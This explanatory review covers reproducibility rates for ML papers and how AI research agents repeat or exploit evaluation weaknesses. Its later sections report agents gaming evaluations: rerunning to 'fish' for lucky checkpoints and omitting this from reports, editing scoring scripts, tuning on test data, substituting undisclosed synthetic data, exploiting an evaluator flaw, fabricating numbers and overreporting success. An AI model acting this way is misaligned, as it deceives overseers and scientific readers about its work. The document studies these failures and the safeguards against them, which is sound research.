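SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, tried to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks ("orals") at ICML 2026, 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. Huxiu's Chinese news article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: we've stopped reading papers", 2026) reports the results. SAI's system downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims. It completed 105 reproductions, of which only 34 confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims and eight confirmed more than 80%.

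About 28 to 30% of the typical paper's claims were confirmed. That share rises to between 42 and 50% if experiments that SAI didn't start, stopped early or lacked the hardware to run are excluded, so a good part of the shortfall isn't evidence that the claims are false. SAI estimated that a complete rerun of a typical paper would cost about $8,900 at public cloud prices. For 17 papers it would cost more than $100,000, and for one of those almost $2.2 million.

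Other failures were due to problems with the papers themselves. Some code didn't run or lacked files, and some gave results that differed from the published ones. Four papers relied on models that were no longer online, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but in the model its authors released, 6.31% had been trained. Readers can confirm this difference without repeating the training.

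### Fixing the target in advance

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less freedom than participants had in the Hugging Face challenge. They selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and, before any agent started, fixed one result to reproduce in each. They chose the experiment that needed the fewest resources but still supported the paper's central claim. For SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, the target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite photographs. The agent had to get close enough to that number with an experiment it ran itself.

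Each agent received the paper, everything the authors had released, and up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced the reported number back to the logs and output files. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents overall.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 14 of 34 (41%) |
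| Code and data | Train the model first | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data, but no code | Write the code from the paper | 4 of 33 (12%) |

The drop from 41% to 12% is larger than chance would plausibly produce, but the drop from 41% to 27% isn't. Without code, another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, did slightly better than DeepSeek, at 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues included about equal numbers of papers from each group, although papers without code are much less common at the conference. Weighted by how common each group is, DeepSeek's rate would be about 30%.

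Most of the failed runs would not have succeeded with more computing time. The average failed run used only 29% of its budget. Among the papers with the largest budgets, 48 runs used 6% of the available time and one succeeded. Many agents made avoidable mistakes. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against a number in the paper. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong model or file. Most successful runs used the authors' main program. When agents had to rebuild a component, the successful ones compared it with a number from the paper before spending computing time on it.

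These rates are probably too low for the best agents now available, because the benchmark left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They may also be too high for new papers, since the original code for the benchmark's papers could have been in the agents' training data.

*Replica*, a set of 310 tasks, has a looser target. For each task, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, removed a results figure from one of 100 well-known papers and asked an agent to recreate it. Agents had only 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor, so the instructions allowed a smaller but faithful version of the experiment. A language model graded each attempt from 0 to 1 on five points: how closely the figure matched the original, whether it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its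 time, and whether the agent worked honestly.

Faraday, a small model trained on the grades, directs a larger coding agent. On tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on, Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks. The same judge supplied both the training signal and these scores, so Faraday may partly have learned what that judge rewards. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but they compared only attempts where the judge already favoured it. The grades are useful for comparing agents, but they don't measure the share of papers reproduced.

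### Why the rates disagree

The published rates run from 8% to 63.5%, and much of that range comes from how each project defined success.

| Project | Papers | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255, close to one person's interests | Most claims hold | 63.5% |
| Gundersen and colleagues | 22, highly cited, with open data | At least one experiment agrees | 50% |
| The same 22 papers | | Every completed experiment agrees | 27% |
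| Hugging Face challenge | 2,226, chosen by participants | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| The same 2,226 papers | | Paper fully reproduced | 12% |
| SAI | 105 ICML orals | More than 80% of claims confirmed | 8% |
| RECLAIM, strongest agent | 100, with affordable experiments | One chosen number reached | 27% |

The same set of experiments can give very different reproduction rates, depending on how many of a paper's claims must be confirmed for it to count as reproduced. Suppose every paper makes five claims, and each claim has a 60% chance of being confirmed, independently of the others. At least one claim would be confirmed in 99% of papers, at least four in 34%, and all five in 8%. In practice, results for claims in the same paper are usually correlated to some extent, which narrows this range.

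The choice of papers matters almost as much. CORE-Bench, an older test for agents, includes only papers whose shared code is known to work, and recent models solve nearly all of it. RECLAIM includes only papers that released enough material to attempt a reproduction, but nobody checked beforehand that the result could be reproduced. Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce only famous papers with public data. The orals SAI tested had impressed reviewers more than almost any other submissions, but they may also involve larger experiments, which are harder to repeat.

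Budgets ranged from 40 hours of a researcher's time to a few dollars of computing. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants got $20 each in computing credit. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) shows that all 750 places were taken within two days. Participants could pay for more computing themselves, but $20 is less than 1/400 of what SAI estimated it would cost to fully rerun a typical oral paper, so many experiments had to be much smaller than the originals.

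Standards also differ on how closely the new numbers must match the published ones. If a paper reports 79% for its method and 75% for the baseline, and a second team gets 76% and 72%, Gundersen and colleagues would count that as a success because the method still beats the baseline by the same margin. RECLAIM would count it as a failure if 76% fell below the required score.

A faithful repetition of an experiment can miss a strict target by chance. Suppose a new run must score no more than one standard deviation (measured between runs) below the published number. If that number came from an ordinary run, a faithful repetition will miss the target 24% of the time. If it came from the best of five runs, the repetition will miss about 55% of the time. In RECLAIM, 76 of the 400 runs followed the paper faithfully and still missed. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether those misses came from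 the agents' errors, chance or hardware differences, because no person repeated the experiments on the same computers.

The last difference is who judged whether a reproduction succeeded. Raff alone judged the reproductions in his study, while RECLAIM used an automated judge whose verdicts were similar to those of three human graders, with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the judge's successes that the graders accepted with the share of the graders' successes that the judge found, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both shares are 0.82, human graders would reject about 13 of the 73 successes that the judge found across all four agents and add about as many others. That would hardly change the overall rate but could change the verdict on a particular paper.

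The agents' own verdicts were much less reliable. They reported success in 128 runs. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the judge confirmed only ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 successes when the judge confirmed 27. A success rate based on the agents' reports would therefore depend heavily on which agent did the work.

### What a failed reproduction shows

A failed reproduction shows that one team didn't get the published result with the materials it had and the effort it made. The claim may be false, the paper may have left out a necessary detail, or the team may have made a mistake. The more often the team would succeed in reproducing a true claim, the more its failure should lower confidence in this one.

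Suppose 80% of published claims are true, and a reproduction wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. Out of every 100 claims, an agent that reproduces half of the true ones will fail on 40 true claims and 18 false ones, so a claim it fails to reproduce still has a 69% chance of being true (40/58). A specialist team that reproduces 95% of the true claims will fail on only 4 true claims and 18 false ones, which lowers the chance after a failure to 18% (4/22). A success by either the agent or the team raises the chance to 95% or more.

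Most of the agents discussed here resemble the first case or are weaker. In RECLAIM, about three quarters of the failures with a known cause came from errors in the reproduction process, such as never running a program or measuring the wrong model. Those runs provide almost no evidence about the papers. An automated system that labelled every failed attempt "not reproducible" would therefore mislabel many papers.

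A team that fails to reproduce a result can make that failure more informative by first reproducing the baseline's published score with the same code and data, which rules out many possible errors of its own. It can also run several seeds and contact the authors, as Raff did. If they don't reply, the team still doesn't know whether the claim is false or the description is incomplete.

Finding the cause of a failure is better still, because anyone can then check it, for example by checking the curvature at α = 2/3, counting how many weights were trained in a released model, or recalculating a score without the padding tokens. In RECLAIM, seven papers listed settings that differed from those published with the model. Such a mismatch could explain a failed rerun and shows what to correct, but it doesn't show which setting produced the published number. Code audits like the one by Iversen and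 colleagues can find similar mismatches without running the full experiment.

Repeated failures to reproduce a result are stronger evidence than a single failure only if the attempts are independent. Ten agents built on the same language model may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and ten teams that follow the same incomplete description may all guess the same wrong learning rate. A failure by another team with different tools and a different reading of the paper is stronger evidence than another failed run of the same agent.

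## How AI agents that run experiments repeat or exploit these failures

AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, now run their own experiments as well as reproducing human papers. An agent proposes a change to a program, trains a model and uses the score to choose what to try next. It often repeats this hundreds of times before a person looks at the results.

An agent repeats a failure when it copies a habit from the papers and code it learned from. For example, it may leave the baseline at its default learning rate because most public code does. It exploits a failure when its reward or instructions favour a high score and it finds that a lucky seed, leaked test data or a slow baseline raises the score more easily than a better method would. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep errors that raise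 the score.

Reminding an agent to tune the baseline may be enough if it skips tuning out of inherited habit. But an agent that gains from a weak baseline has a reason to ignore the reminder, so someone else has to control the comparison.

### One hundred worthless changes

Suppose a baseline averages 80 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. An agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, trains each with one seed and keeps the best. By the best-of-n formula used earlier for seeds, the winner will score about 2.5 points above the average, so the agent will report 82.5 against 80. There is a 90% chance that at least one change appears to gain two points or more.

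An agent that starts from one baseline run and adopts every change that beats the best result so far will adopt about four of the 100 on average. Each will appear better than the last, so the log will look like steady progress.

Even if one of the 100 changes truly adds a point and the other 99 do nothing, the real improvement will rank first only about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, the agent reports a worthless change and discards the good one.

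A person who tried 100 variants would have the same problem, but agents make searches of this size routine. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the coding agent Codex typically wrote one long script within the first hour, then let it run more than a hundred experiments without analysing any of them along the way.

### Selection by test score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a research project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that no language model could have memorised, in which a program sorts sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

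Both systems have a component that compares candidate experiments and picks the one to develop or report. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues collected five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. If a component did not use test scores, its choices would not have changed. The table shows the components' choices over 200 trials per condition.

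| Candidate's validation rank | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Agent Laboratory's shift is partly reasonable, since a careful researcher would also distrust a model that does very well on validation data and very badly on test data. But that can't explain why The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score half the time. The experiment doesn't measure how much such choices inflate published scores. In ordinary projects, validation and test scores mostly agree, so the gain is probably closer to the 0.1 to 1.6 points that Fregonara and colleagues found for tuning on the test set.

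The AI Scientist v2 also favoured easy benchmarks when its prompt included the best published score for each dataset. When Luo and colleagues asked it to pick four of 20 datasets without those scores, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. With the scores, that share rose to 47.1%. It could have inherited this preference from human authors, who also like benchmarks with impressive numbers. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of which datasets they were.

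Those systems used models that are now old. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI tested two much stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

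Both models struggled, and both began repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. When Epoch excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5 had no improvement left, and Sol had 15% of SDPO's gain at equal training time. A more generous estimate, which ignores how much Sol's method slowed training, is 35%.

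Owen and Bye think the models were probably reward hacking, pursuing the score instead of the purpose of the task, though they can't rule out confusion. The trial covered only one task and two models, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. But it's hard to call the behaviour an inherited habit, because the model wrote that it was fishing.

### Changing the data instead of reading the answers

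To look for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A system cannot predict which labels were flipped without seeing the test labels, so accuracy much above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest leakage.

The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had not peeked but had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and the finished papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. According to one of its logs, the synthetic data was meant to make training faster. That sounds like a prototyping shortcut that stayed in the final experiment, which could also happen to a hurried student, but it still makes the reported accuracy meaningless.

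Zhong and colleagues found more serious cases when they gave an agent 12 scientific tasks with the original papers, code and data. In five tasks, the agent gamed the evaluation in at least one of these ways: it reported only a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose settings, changed the scoring script, or wrote final outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues attributed much of this to the repositories, which often lacked a clear metric, fixed splits or a complete evaluation script. When these are missing, an agent told to raise its score can do so by choosing how the score is defined.

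### Ten times faster than what?

When agents optimize programs, the score is usually a speedup, which a slow baseline inflates, as it did with the fluid equations. In *AutoTuneBench*, Chen (2026) had an agent rewrite small programs for graphics processors. Its best version of one operation ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the program the search started from. Both measurements are correct, but the larger one includes the starting program's roughly fivefold speedup over the draft, which the agent did not produce.

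Chen also compared the agent with random edits to the same kind of program. The random edits eventually produced an equally fast version, because the task had a limit that any competent attempt could reach. The language model was more reliable, producing 11 to 14 usable attempts out of 20, compared with 3 for random edits. Without this comparison, the agent would have got credit for a speed that random edits could also reach.

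Some speedups weren't real. Two tasks involved functions related to ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged. The test inputs all happened to be positive, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed the correctness check and appeared to be 61,000 times faster.

The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent from Sakana AI. By Chen's account, it found a memory flaw in the evaluation code and exploited it. After the hacked results were removed, the claimed speedup fell from 3.13 times (68% less running time) to 1.49 times (33% less). Chen lists this case with the weak baselines, but a stronger baseline alone wouldn't have exposed the flaw, because it was in the test of the agent's programs and not in the programs they were compared with.

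### Numbers without an experiment

An agent can also skip the experiment. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, presents a system that compares AI-written papers with their code. A coding agent lists the numerical results and figures in a paper, looks for the code behind each one, and runs that code when reading it isn't enough. Of 6,978 claims in 144 papers, the system confirmed 50.0%, couldn't verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

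"Fabricated" is a strong word for this category, which covers any mismatch between the paper, the code and the results, including ordinary bugs. About 40% of the mismatches, or about 8% of all claims, involved mock data in place of real data, or simulated or fixed values in place of part of an experiment. In one conference submission, the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5%. Most of the remaining mismatches were wrong formulas, steps carried out differently from the description, or numbers that contradicted saved results.

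Six researchers checked the system's work on 30 papers and confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications it had reported there. They didn't look for ones it had missed.

The overall rate is a poor guide to any particular system, because rates vary widely between sources. FARS, an automated research system from 2026, had mismatches in 0.4% of its claims. Rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, had them in 53.6%. These rejected submissions supplied a fifth of all the claims and half of the mismatches. The rate for accepted submissions was much lower, at about 12%, mainly because the verification system couldn't verify 68.5% of their claims. More than a third of the claims it could settle were mismatches.

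A more recent test indicates that newer systems haven't solved the problem, despite what FARS might suggest. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine current models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the model described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 clean papers out of 15, but it was also the judge, so its result deserves some suspicion. These weren't machine learning problems, and agents may behave better in a field where they can run every experiment themselves.

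### Evidence of careful work

The largest study of agent-run research had more favourable results. From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories let 936 agents work for 12 weeks on alphaXiv. People set the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments and published 936 studies. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour, reproducibility detail, clarity and how well claims matched the evidence, but lower on novelty and significance. Agents also often retracted mistaken claims in public before publication, and they reported negative findings as often as positive ones.

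Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with human ones and gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, according to the Russian news article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) ("Almost a thousand AI agents created a scientific community with its own journal in three months"). But Chen and colleagues found that AI reviewers missed more than 85% of the mismatches that FABSCORE detected, because the reviewers mostly read the text and not the code. An agent that documents its controls thoroughly will score well with such a judge even if the code contains an error.

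The rigour scores don't measure how many results are right. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when reviewers' key criticisms were checked by rerunning code and examining data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases already had important criticisms against them, so the share among all 936 studies is probably lower.

Measured performance provides better evidence. After problems with raw repositories, Zhong and colleagues rebuilt 20 scientific benchmarks with verified baselines and hidden test sets. Four agents each had 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve on the best published results. Their average gains were between 4.4% and 10.4%, and audits found no gaming. The claim that agents improved every benchmark is less impressive than it sounds, because it uses the best of four agents on each benchmark, judged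 on the test set. The average gains don't depend on this selection. Individual agents finished below the baseline in 11 of 80 cases.

To test whether ordinary tuning could have produced the same gains, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same time and hardware on six benchmarks but allowed it only to search for better hyperparameters. The gains without that restriction are means over four runs.

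| Benchmark | Had the original authors tuned the baseline? | Gain with any change | Gain with tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

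Tuning alone recovered about a tenth of the three largest gains, so weak hyperparameters can't explain most of those gains. It recovered almost half of the gains on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the only two of the six whose original authors had not tuned the baseline. Ten of the 20 baselines in the collection were untuned, and a fair part of the agents' success on those may come from beating a badly tuned method.

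The other gains are real but mostly did not come from new ideas. On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced one well-known object detector with another. On PFDelta, only two of four runs found a better training objective, which is closer to research. Those two runs gained about 65%, and the other two gained about 30%.

In a case from Hugging Face, an AI agent improved on a baseline that staff had developed through comparisons and experiments using more than 200,000 hours of processor time. The baseline was a mixture of training data for models that handle images and text. With 11,000 hours, the agent found a mixture that raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, and it also uncovered flaws in the benchmarks.

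### Safeguards and what each one catches

Written instructions are a weak safeguard. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* quotes an expert reviewer who wrote that an agent's results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Chen instead enforces the rules in code. AutoTuneBench's results database, for example, rejects any measurement of a serving system that doesn't use the required pair of seeds.

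#### Test data the agent never sees

In Zhong and colleagues' protocol, the research agent sees only training and validation data, and a second agent runs the submitted model on the test set. This separation stops the research agent from choosing settings by test score, copying answers or rewriting the scoring script. A third agent audits the logs for misconduct. The auditing agents flagged all five known cases from the earlier trial, so the absence of flags in the later runs is some evidence that those runs were clean, although the five known cases were blatant.

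People can undo the protection of hidden test scores by using them to select results afterwards. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents pick training data for a language model over five rounds. They see scores on one set of tests, and the final scores come from a second, hidden set. When the round was chosen by the visible scores, Codex improved the models by an average of 0.6 points. The paper also lists the best hidden score in each subject from any round, and by that measure the average gain would be 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues rightly warn that these best scores don't describe any single usable model.

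#### Fresh seeds after selection

In the example with 100 worthless changes, the agent could retrain the winner and the baseline ten times each with new seeds. These 20 extra runs would reduce the expected gain from 2.5 points to zero, with a standard error of 0.45. Training every candidate with three seeds from the start would take 200 extra runs and still leave a false gain of about 1.4 points, because the agent would again report the highest of 100 noisy averages.

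The baseline needs new runs too. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete to train a model in as few steps as possible, starting from a leaderboard entry accepted at 3,250 steps. Under the company's own check, the same entry needed 3,290 steps. An agent measured against the wrong number starts with a 40-step advantage or handicap. Running more seeds does not fix leakage or poor tuning.

#### Equal tuning budgets

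The tuning-only experiment above is a good model for tuning an agent's baseline fairly, because it used the same agent, hardware and time limit. In one set of instructions meant to make agents more ambitious, Zhong and colleagues forbid them to tune the baseline or run it with more seeds. This saves computing time for new ideas, which is reasonable if the aim is simply a better model. But it provides weak evidence that a particular idea caused the improvement, so someone has to tune the baseline separately to support that claim.

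#### Complete logs

Logs can expose discarded runs, substituted data and invented numbers. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether projects contained one of four flaws; half of the projects did. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

The judge's flags are useful but far from proof. It detected 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a given flaw, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have it. The researchers inserted many of the flaws by hand, and an agent that hides what it did would be harder to catch.

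Logs also reveal accidents. In Chen's project, a default setting cut off 97.3% of the language model's 148 replies mid-file. The failures looked like a limit of the model's ability, and only the logged reply lengths showed the real cause.

#### Independent reruns

Someone else who reruns an experiment catches reported numbers that no code produces and improvements that depend on one machine. Chen found a setting that made a language-model server 17% faster on one computer but only 0.5% faster on another with the same hardware.

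Rerunning a method in a new setting can catch problems that held-out test data misses. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents looked for ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. On a scale where 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one and 1 means it reaches its full ability, two human researchers scored 0.23 and the agents scored 0.97. Anthropic, which ran the experiment, always measured this on held-out test data. The agents repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, but the larger problem was that their best method didn't generalize well. It scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but 0.47 on checking code, and it improved one of Anthropic's production models by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The held-out tests couldn't have revealed this because they all used the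 same two small models to which the agents had fitted their method.
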